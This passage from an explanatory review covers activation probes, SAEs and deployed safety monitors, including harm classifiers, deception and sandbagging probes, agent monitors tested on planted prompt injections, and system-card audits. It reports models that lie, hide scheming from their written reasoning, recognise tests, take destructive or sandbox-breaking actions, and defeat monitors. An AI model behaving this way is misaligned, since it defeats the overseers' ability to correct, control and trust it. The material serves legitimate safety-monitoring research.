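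For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and used another 50 of each to choose the layer. The simplest direction was the difference between the harmful and harmless averages. A second method adjusted that difference step by step to raise the share of harmful–harmless pairs that it ranked correctly. The test set contained 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts, including three collections not used in the fitting, one of which consisted of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

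The adjusted directions had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and a mean TPR of 0.797 at 1% FPR, compared with 0.975 and 0.706 for the simple differences. The AUROCs differed by only 0.007, but the adjusted directions caught about nine percentage points more of the harmful prompts. The TPR figures are less certain than they look, because with 750 harmless prompts the 1% threshold depends on the seven or eight that score highest.

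With the adjusted directions, abliterating a chat model to remove refusal changed its AUROC by at most 0.007. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

Purpose-built classifiers, which read the text of the request rather than another model's activations, gave mixed results on the same prompts. The true positive rate was 0.932 for Llama Guard 3, 0.996 for WildGuard, and 0.304 for Google's ShieldGemma. Each took 50 to 90 milliseconds per request, compared with about 4 milliseconds for a probe added to a model that is already running.

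### Two good directions 73 degrees apart

In the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to two summaries of each prompt's activations. One was the activation at the last token, and the other was the largest value in each activation dimension across all tokens (max pooling).

The max-pooled and last-token directions were about 73 degrees apart on average, a cosine similarity of 0.29. Each had a mean AUROC of about 0.99 on the kind of input it was fitted to. On the other kind, the max-pooled direction had an AUROC of 0.983 and the last-token direction had 0.940.

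However, harm isn't readable along every direction. When Llorente-Saguer removed the simple difference direction and fitted a new one to the same kind of input, the mean AUROC fell to 0.780 for last-token activations and 0.598 for max-pooled ones (the latter on prompts without chat formatting). So most of the signal lay along a single direction, which differed between the two ways of pooling.

A detector therefore doesn't need to find a unique harm feature. Max pooling, for example, may take the first number of the activation from one token and the second from another, so the resulting vector may not match any activation the network computed. A direction fitted to such vectors cannot be a variable that the network uses in that form, yet it detects harm very well.

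The models may still have a single harm variable despite this result, because two directions that are far apart can both overlap with the same third one, as with the directions for different kinds of refusal. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the two ways of pooling give different views of one feature or find separate features, but the answer doesn't matter for an alarm on familiar prompts.

If further training alters one of the two directions, an alarm built on it may fail while an alarm built on the other keeps working. The company could not have used their records to choose between them, because the records were equally good.

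### When a direction stops working

Companies often train a base model into several later versions and would like to use the same probe on all of them. Llorente-Saguer tested whether a probe carries over by fitting the simple difference direction on each base model and applying it unchanged to the chat version. In three of the four families, it worked almost as well as a direction fitted on the chat model, with AUROC lower by at most 0.010 and TPR by at most 0.073.

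Gemma-3 was the exception. The directions for its base and chat models were 73 degrees apart, which matches the angle in the pooling result only by coincidence. At a 1% false positive rate, the base model's direction caught 70.6% of harmful prompts on the base model but 17.5% on the chat model. A direction fitted on the chat model caught 75.1% there. The base direction's AUROC on the chat model was still 0.922, which many people would accept.

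The size of the rotation probably explains part of the difference between families. If harmless prompts varied equally in all directions, a probe θ degrees away from the best direction would keep a fraction cos θ of the gap between harmful and harmless scores, which is 82% at 35 degrees and 29% at 73 degrees. Gemma-3's AUROC would then have fallen to about 0.72. It fell less than that, so the angle alone doesn't predict how well a direction will transfer.

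*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, across four model families, probes for harmful requests fitted on a base model kept a similar AUROC on a chat version and on a reasoning model derived from it, even though the corresponding direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees in both. But a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful and lost much of their advantage over looking only at the words.

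The company can easily repair the Gemma-3 failure if it knows about it, because 100 labelled prompts of each kind are enough to fit a new direction. But the case shows that good performance on one version of a model is weak evidence of good performance on the next, even when the request and the definition of harm are the same. It doesn't show that a variable with a clear meaning would have kept working. Llorente-Saguer did not compare the directions with SAE entries, and training could rotate a direction that denotes harm as easily as one that mixes several things.

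### How many alarms are true

The practical cost depends on how rare harmful requests are. If a share π of requests is harmful, the share of alarms that are true is

π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

The table uses the earlier example of 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, so a 1% FPR gives 999 false alarms.

| Alarm | TPR at 1% FPR | Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
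|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted direction, average of 12 models | 0.797 | 79.7 | 999 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-3 chat model, its own direction | 0.751 | 75.1 | 999 | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3 chat model, the base model's direction | 0.175 | 17.5 | 999 | 1.7% |
| A perfect detector of harmful requests | 1 | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |

Even when the probe works as intended, only about 7% of its alarms are true. Catching every harmful request would raise that share to 9%, because the false alarms outnumber all the harmful requests ten to one. For half of the alarms to be true at a TPR of 0.797, the company would need an FPR of about 0.08%, or one false alarm per 1,250 harmless requests. A test set with 750 harmless prompts is too small to tell whether a probe achieves this.

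The table also shows why the company might not notice the failure on Gemma-3. Total alarms would fall by only 5%, from about 1,074 to about 1,017, while the number of harmful requests caught would fall by more than three quarters. Most alarms were already false, and staff would see just as many false ones as before. To find the problem, the company would have to retest the alarm with known harmful requests or review a sample of the traffic it let through.

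These figures also depend on the company resetting the threshold on harmless prompts after each change to the model. If it keeps the old threshold, the false alarm rate can change too.

### Probes that respond to format

Good scores can result from how the examples were assembled. In Llorente-Saguer's data, all the harmful prompts used for fitting ended in a full stop, and almost none of the harmless ones did. A rule based only on final punctuation would have had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer noticed this in advance and stripped the punctuation from every prompt. Otherwise, the fitted direction could have merely detected full stops, and only the harmful test collections without full stops would have revealed the problem.

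The DeepMind team used SAEs to find a similar flaw in its data. One of the entries that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set included questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before training any probes. Smith and colleagues point out that this helped the linear probe, which would presumably have learned the same patterns otherwise.

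Kantamneni and colleagues found an entry that distinguished texts written by people from texts written by ChatGPT with an AUROC of 0.82. It responded mainly to full stops, and the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with one. In another of their datasets, an entry for strings of numbers identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUROC of 0.78.

In these cases, named features helped people inspect the training data but did not improve detection. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that an ordinary probe can also be used to inspect data, though less conveniently. They ran a probe that detects ChatGPT's writing over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation.

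The problem also occurs outside harmful requests. *Decodability is Not Causality* cites a 2026 paper, *Linear probes detect task format, not reasoning mode in language model hidden states*.

Formatting can also mislead a classifier after deployment. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) altered 1,000 prompts, either by making small changes to wording and punctuation or by surrounding the request with irrelevant context and formatting. In all 27 SAEs they tested, the added context and formatting shifted the entries' activity more than the small changes did, although the request stayed the same.

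Mei and Ma then trained linear safety classifiers on the SAE coefficients of two models. The coefficients that shifted most consistently when a prompt was altered changed the classifier's score 11 to 17 times as much as other coefficients with similar classifier weights. By measuring these shifts on a few altered versions of a prompt, they could predict which prompts the classifier would repeatedly get wrong on further versions. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.935 for one model and 0.958 for the other, compared with 0.863 and 0.901 from the classifier's original margin alone.

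This is a real use for SAEs in monitoring, but the method does not use the meanings of the entries. It only requires splitting the classifier's score into parts that can be tracked separately. Splitting a composite in some other way could also supply such parts, but Mei and Ma did not test this.

### Deception probes

Deception is harder to detect than harmful requests because the monitor must look for something in the model rather than in the user's text. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model's activations to tell deceptive responses from honest ones. Later researchers have reused their test sets. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, also found plain linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deception.

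In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used these test sets to study why such probes often fail in new situations. They trained a linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-playing scenarios, averaging the activations over each response. They tested it on two sets about insider trading, Report and Confirm, and on one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 on Confirm and 0.706 on Report. On sandbagging it was 0.606, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

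The activations contained the information needed for detection in the test situations. Yoo and Skapars calculated the top 100 principal components of the role-playing activations, the perpendicular directions along which those activations vary most. Probes trained on examples from the test situations, using only these components, had AUROCs of 0.869 to 0.950. The role-playing probe had therefore learned a direction that worked for role-playing but for little else.

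The researchers next looked for a subset of the components that would let a probe trained only on role-playing transfer. Their search added one component at a time, keeping whichever most improved the score on labelled test examples, and needed only 8 to 15. It raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on Report and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. These scores are an upper limit on what selecting components can achieve, because a developer wouldn't have labelled examples of the situation to be detected.

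The components that the original probe relied on most were not the ones that transferred. A probe restricted to them did about as well as the original. A high weight therefore does not indicate that a component captures deception in general.

The most interesting result for the denotation claim came from choosing components by their descriptions. Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the role-playing examples at each component's two extremes. The model described the contrast between them and rated from 1 to 10 how well that contrast would carry over to other situations. The highest score was 6, which 19 components received in both runs. A probe that used only those 19 had an AUROC of 0.881 on Report and 0.662 on sandbagging, which closed 78% and 25% of the gap to the upper limit.

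| Probe trained on role-playing | Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labelled test examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |

This is the best evidence among these detection tests that knowing what a variable stands for can help an alarm work in new situations. The description was useful before anyone had an example of the new situation, when a record of past predictions can't help. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one layer of one 8-billion-parameter model and one training set, and the improvement on sandbagging was small. On the Confirm set, the original probe already did so well that the comparison was uninformative. Yoo and Skapars also did not change the components inside the model, so the descriptions may be wrong about what those components represent.

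Labels on SAE entries have done less well. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested 38 models in a game where lying about their faction helped them win, and all 38 lied. SAE entries with automatic labels gave only a weak signal of the lying. In a separate setting about insider trading, unlabelled activations taken together separated the deceptive responses from the honest ones as groups, but the researchers could not turn this separation into a usable control.

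### What a deception label covers

A high score on a deception test does not establish what the probe has detected. Deception tests need examples in which someone knows that the model is deceiving. The simplest way to get them is to have the model play a deceptive character or to pressure it into lying. In the data that Yoo and Skapars used for training, GPT-4o labelled each role-played response as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and they removed the ambiguous ones.

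A role-played lie is a false statement, made by a dishonest character, in a story where the reader expects a lie. The model may not be trying to mislead the person who wrote the prompt, who knows that the character is lying. A probe could learn to detect the falsehood, the dishonest character, the expected lie, or a mixture of these, and have the same AUROC on other role-playing examples.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, wanted a probe that detects dishonesty rather than factual error. For one dataset, they first asked neutral questions to check that the model knew the correct answer, such as the year the Eiffel Tower was finished. They then kept only the cases in which the model gave a different answer under pressure, for example when the prompt said that the user's boss believes another date and the assistant must agree.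 This rules out honest mistakes, but the remaining cases show a model giving in to a user, which is still quite different from a model hiding its aims from its developers.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this objection to earlier tests in general. A deception detector is meant to catch a model that strategically tries to deceive its users and developers, and it isn't always clear that the situations in existing tests involve such deception. The paper concentrates on strategic deception because a model that understands its situation might also try to defeat other ways of catching it. A detector that works only on models with no reason to resist it would miss the models people most want to catch.

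A strategically deceptive model could also mislead without saying anything false, by leaving out a crucial fact. A probe that learned to recognise statements the model knows to be false would have nothing to detect in such a response, however well it did on role-played lies. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists the lack of methods and benchmarks for deception by omission among the main gaps in research.

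The same paper recommends that evaluators vary a model's incentives and the amount of oversight, and compare its behaviour across the conditions. If a model reports a trade honestly when someone is checking and conceals it when nobody is, the comparison shows that the concealment is strategic, even though nobody told the model to lie. But this works only if the model can't tell the test from real use. A model that recognises the test can behave well in every condition, leaving the researchers with no deceptive examples to label.

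A few positive examples might be enough to train a probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on between one and ten positive examples and compared balanced training sets with sets that added hundreds of negative ones. Averaged over the five best types of probe, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.045 for spam email and 0.055 for dishonest answers. Asking a language model to write more positive examples also helped, by about as much as doubling the number of real ones. With too many generated examples, the probes seemed to learn the style of the generated text, and performance got worse.

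Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that spam is an easy concept for a language model, so success at detecting it doesn't guarantee success with an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. The test sets also contained the same sort of spam or dishonesty as the training sets, except in one extra test on text messages, where the additional negatives lowered the share of spam that the probes caught at a 1% false positive rate. A developer with three examples of a model hiding its aims could fit a probe, but would have almost no data left to test whether it had learned the concealment or something else the examples happened to share.

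## Monitors in deployed systems and audits before release

Companies have far more examples of users asking for dangerous help than of models hiding their aims. They can collect and label thousands of these requests, and the monitors they have built this way are the best practical evidence that a composite variable is enough for monitoring.

### Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues built probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the monitors that Google now runs on Gemini. The monitor handles a prompt in four steps:

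1. While Gemini reads the prompt, the monitor copies the activation at every token from one layer near the middle.
2. A small neural network transforms each token's activation separately.
3. The probe turns each result into a score and pools the scores of all the tokens into one number.
4. If that number falls between a low and a high threshold, a language model reads the prompt and decides. Otherwise the probe's result stands.

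No step requires knowing what the probe's weights stand for. The researchers trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the copy with the lowest error on validation prompts. They needed only one good copy, so they did not have to check whether the 100 copies agreed, as someone looking for canonical variables would.

The thresholds were chosen to minimise a weighted error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. A false alarm on a harmless security question, such as how hackers got into Equifax in 2017, counted less than a missed attack.

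On test prompts that differed from the training prompts, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same test prompts, had an error of 2.04% and cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, with Flash run on only about 8% of the prompts. The error bars are wide, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving in cost.

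A low-compute probe and a high-compute language model classifier can do better together than the classifier alone because they make different mistakes. If the probe clears a prompt that the language model would have wrongly flagged, the system avoids a false alarm.

### Long prompts

At first, the probes did poorly on long prompts. The researchers inserted requests for help with attacks into ordinary code, creating prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe trained on short prompts, which averaged its scores across tokens, missed 99% of these requests.

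Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average score is 4.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

Using the highest token score instead of the average removes this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold. A harmless prompt of 200 tokens then has a 0.02% chance of setting off the alarm, while one of 900,000 tokens has a chance of about 59%. One probe that used the highest score caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

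The probe that the researchers selected takes a weighted average of the scores in each run of ten consecutive tokens, then uses the highest average. Averaging reduces the effect of a single odd token, and taking the highest average lets a harmful passage stand out however long the prompt is.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed | Weighted error |
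|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, long prompts added to training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

Adding long prompts to the training data worked about as well as changing the pooling, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations for long prompts do not fit in the chips' memory. Neither fix used a named feature. The researchers had to understand how average pooling behaves over long inputs, and it would behave the same way in a probe built on a labelled SAE entry.

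AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that perform best, tried about 2,500 probe designs for the same problem. It arrived at similar ways of using the highest scores.

Even with the new pooling, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, although its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised, compared with 21% for Flash. The researchers conclude that a monitor needs both a suitable design and varied training data. More generally, monitors can weaken when people optimise inputs or models against them.

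### Anthropic's classifiers

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues described encountering the dilution problem at Anthropic in 2025 while trying to detect requests for information about biological weapons. A linear probe on the average activation did worse than the smallest separate text classifier they tested.

They then trained a probe the same way but applied it differently. It scored each token, kept a running average that gave half the weight to the newest token, and used the highest value the average reached. This probe performed about as well as a text classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Since training was the same, the improvement came from how the token scores were combined, not from a more meaningful direction.

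In the same work, the researchers also retrained only the last layer or layers of the monitored model as a classifier. On held-out data like the training data, these classifiers had clearly higher loss than fully trained ones that did equally well on the harder test set. A developer who chose a monitor by those losses alone would have underrated the partly retrained classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that checks both users' requests and the model's answers. Its probe reads activations from every layer and updates its score at each token as the model writes.

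This makes training difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. If two conversations begin with the same chemistry homework and only one turns to weapons, ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, since the opening appears once with each label. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores. The probe can then score the opening low with little increase in training loss, and raise the score when the conversation turns to weapons. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single token could not set off the alarm.

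These choices probably make the score track more closely whether harmful content has appeared yet, which is a definite property. The researchers made these choices because they helped the probe stop more attacks. They didn't test whether the probe denotes that property.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a text classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. During a month of monitoring real traffic, from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of all traffic to the text classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. Fewer than one in a hundred referrals led to a refusal. The probe could be wrong that often because a referral alone does not affect the user.

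Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that needed about a fortieth of the computation of a text classifier that reads everything. Running it adds about 1% in computation, compared with 23.7% for the company's first version. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. No single approach drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

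Part of this success came from combining different kinds of evidence. On a collection of jailbreak attempts, the probe's ranking agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, so averaging the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than averaging two text classifiers. Activations can therefore improve a monitor even when nobody knows what the probe detects in them.

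### What an alarm claims

These two systems had large test sets, and Anthropic's also ran on real traffic. Monitors for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, are often tested much less. In the October 2026 audit *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao asks when a probe's test score justifies acting on its alarms.

Gao separates three claims a developer may make, each of which needs more evidence than the one before. The first is that activations contain information that predicts the outcome. The second is that they improve on predictions made from the visible text. The third is that an alarm with a fixed threshold stays within its false-alarm limit and catches enough cases.

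The third claim depends on what counts as one case. Suppose that an agent may try a task ten times and that each harmless attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm during the task is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A company that tested individual attempts and promised a 5% rate would interrupt 40% of its harmless tasks.

The claim also needs enough harmless cases to set the threshold. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. If more than 5% of all harmless cases would score above that threshold, the chance that none of the m did so is below 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 5%, the developer needs 0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m must be at least 59. One of Gao's four settings, where agents operated business software through a browser, had only 23 harmless cases. The probe had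 an AUROC of 0.874, but no threshold met the rules, even for a 10% limit.

Gao tested probes on AgentDojo, where a tool returns text containing planted instructions that the agent should ignore. The probes used activations from before the agent's next action to predict whether it would follow those instructions. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% for another probe and 20% for a monitor that combined activations with text. With the threshold meant for 10%, the combined monitor caught the same cases as a text-only monitor.

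Activations helped more in the other two settings. Adding them to a text-based monitor raised the detection rate at the 5% limit from 38% to 64% for recognising high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for predicting refusals. Both improved rates are below the 80% Gao had required in advance, and none of the four settings supported the third claim.

The agent tests covered one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo provided 38 of the 40 cases that Gao had planned for. These tests are better evidence that testing can be inadequate than that activation monitors fail in general.

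Even an SAE entry that denoted "obeying planted instructions" would still need a threshold, at least 59 harmless cases for a 5% limit, and evidence that the threshold carries over to new tasks. Its threshold might carry over better than a composite's, but the audit did not test this.

Gao also notes a limit on what any internal variable can add. For a fixed model, the activations follow from the text it has read. If O is everything the model has read, A the activations and Y the outcome, then

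I(Y; A | O) = 0

Someone who knew O and could make perfect use of it would learn nothing more about Y from A. If a probe outperforms a text classifier, this shows that some information is easier to extract from the activations, but not that the probe has found a hidden intention that an ideal reader of the same text could not infer.

### An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing a model, developers also look for problems that nobody has labelled. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes tests in which the model has a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been sharing the company's proprietary techniques with students and can delete the evidence without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4 had taken misaligned actions in about 11% of these scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none in 100. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked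 in more than 80% of its responses that the scenario looked like a test.

The good result might therefore depend on the model recognising tests. Researchers could count the remarks, but they had no labels for cases where the model recognised a test without saying so. They used an SAE to compare the model with an earlier snapshot from its training and looked for entries that had become more active on the test scenarios. One of these entries was labelled "fake or suspicious content".

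They then assembled 14 directions that might help the model recognise tests. Ten were SAE entries, and four were differences between activations on contrasting prompts, such as one that introduced a fictional scenario and one that introduced a real one. They subtracted each direction at every token and reran the scenarios.

Every direction reduced the remarks about testing. Some also raised the rate of misaligned actions to as much as 8–9%, but most raised it to between 1% and 5% or had no effect. Ten random SAE entries, subtracted with the same strength, reduced the remarks less and produced no misaligned actions, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the effect. The SAE entries worked no better as steering directions than the plain differences.

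The 8–9% is the highest result among 14 directions, at strengths the researchers chose to give large effects without garbling the output. It isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in use. The effect was only a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research and absent in scenarios about financial crime.

The meaning of the direction matters more in the audit than in an alarm. Suppose the subtracted direction is half "this is a test" and half "behave ethically". Subtracting it could make the model misbehave even if recognising tests had nothing to do with its good behaviour. Such a mixture is acceptable in an alarm as long as it detects the right cases. In the audit, the researchers wanted to know why the model behaved well, and the mixture would lead them to the wrong explanation.

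Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour and the texts that activate the SAE entries do not seem to be about ethics. This argument relies on what the directions denote and could not have been made from the numbers alone. In at least some transcripts, the subtraction may simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

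The researchers also tested these directions without intervening on the model. They sampled 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot and checked whether four of the SAE entries predicted which ones would be misaligned. Among responses that did not mention testing, the prediction was better than chance but weak. Subtracting the entries could thus change the model's behaviour even though they were a poor monitor for it.

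### Searching for a planted goal

Auditing methods are hard to test on real models because nobody knows in advance what the audit should find. In a 2025 auditing game, researchers avoided this problem by training an existing model to pursue a hidden goal. Teams that did not know the goal then tried to find it, and SAEs helped them.

The game shows that a dictionary can bring something to an auditor's attention without labelled examples of it. A linear probe could not have done this, because the teams did not know what to train it on. But the evidence covers only a deliberately planted goal, and the teams knew there was something to find. A goal that arises during ordinary training might leave weaker or more scattered traces.

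### Internal features in recent system cards

Anthropic recommended making audits of model internals a standard part of safety testing before release, and its 2026 system cards include them. The audits mostly use internal features to check whether the model's behaviour and written reasoning are misleading.

According to the summary in *Section 4a*, features for rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation were regularly active in Claude Mythos Preview while it misbehaved, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive.

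The second statement requires a precise label. If an entry labelled "rule violation" is active while the model deletes a file, the entry may stand for the model's judgement of its own action, or only for the presence of a rule and a forbidden action in the text. Either would make the entry active, but only the first would show that the model is aware of breaking a rule. One way to distinguish them would be to check whether the entry is equally active when the model reads about somebody else breaking a rule.

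The table of contents of another Anthropic system card lists feature activation monitoring among the follow-up investigations of cases in which a model left out concerning information. It also lists a section on the model's internal conflation of roleplay with deception. If a feature labelled "deception" is active during both, an auditor could mistake a model playing a villain for one lying to its user.

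Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the analysis of model internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment. It also reports that the model is among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which the company treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Auditors therefore have a reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

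According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and lists interpretability research, monitoring during training and outside testing among its sources of evidence.

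### Known and unknown targets

The pragmatic position is strongest when developers know what they want to detect. A company that wants to catch requests for cyberattacks can label examples, count a probe's errors and replace the probe if it fails, so it can judge the probe by its results without asking what its weights represent.

An auditor searching for an unknown problem has no outcome data to fit a composite to. Someone has to look through a list of active entries or unusual differences and notice a worrying one, which requires variables that a person can describe. But the description only has to be good enough to suggest a test. For example, the entry labelled "fake or suspicious content" was a useful lead for researchers investigating whether the model recognised evaluations, although the label does not mention them. A misleading label at this stage wastes some time, but the next experiment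 can expose it.

The requirement is stricter when an auditor uses a representation to conclude that a model behaved well partly because it recognised a test, or that it knew it was breaking a rule. The auditor must then be right about what the representation denotes in those transcripts, and accurate predictions elsewhere cannot establish that.

Finding no problem is also weaker evidence than finding one. If a dictionary entry points to a hidden goal, the auditor can look for behaviour that the goal would explain. If no entry does, a hidden goal may still be missing from the dictionary or mislabelled, so audits of this kind cannot rule out a problem.

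Once an audit has identified a problem, researchers can build a monitor for it by collecting examples, fitting an ordinary probe and measuring its errors, as they would for cyberattack requests. But for test recognition, the easiest examples to label are those in which the model's output mentions a possible test. A probe fitted to them may learn to detect the mention and miss cases in which the model recognizes a possible test but its output doesn't mention it.
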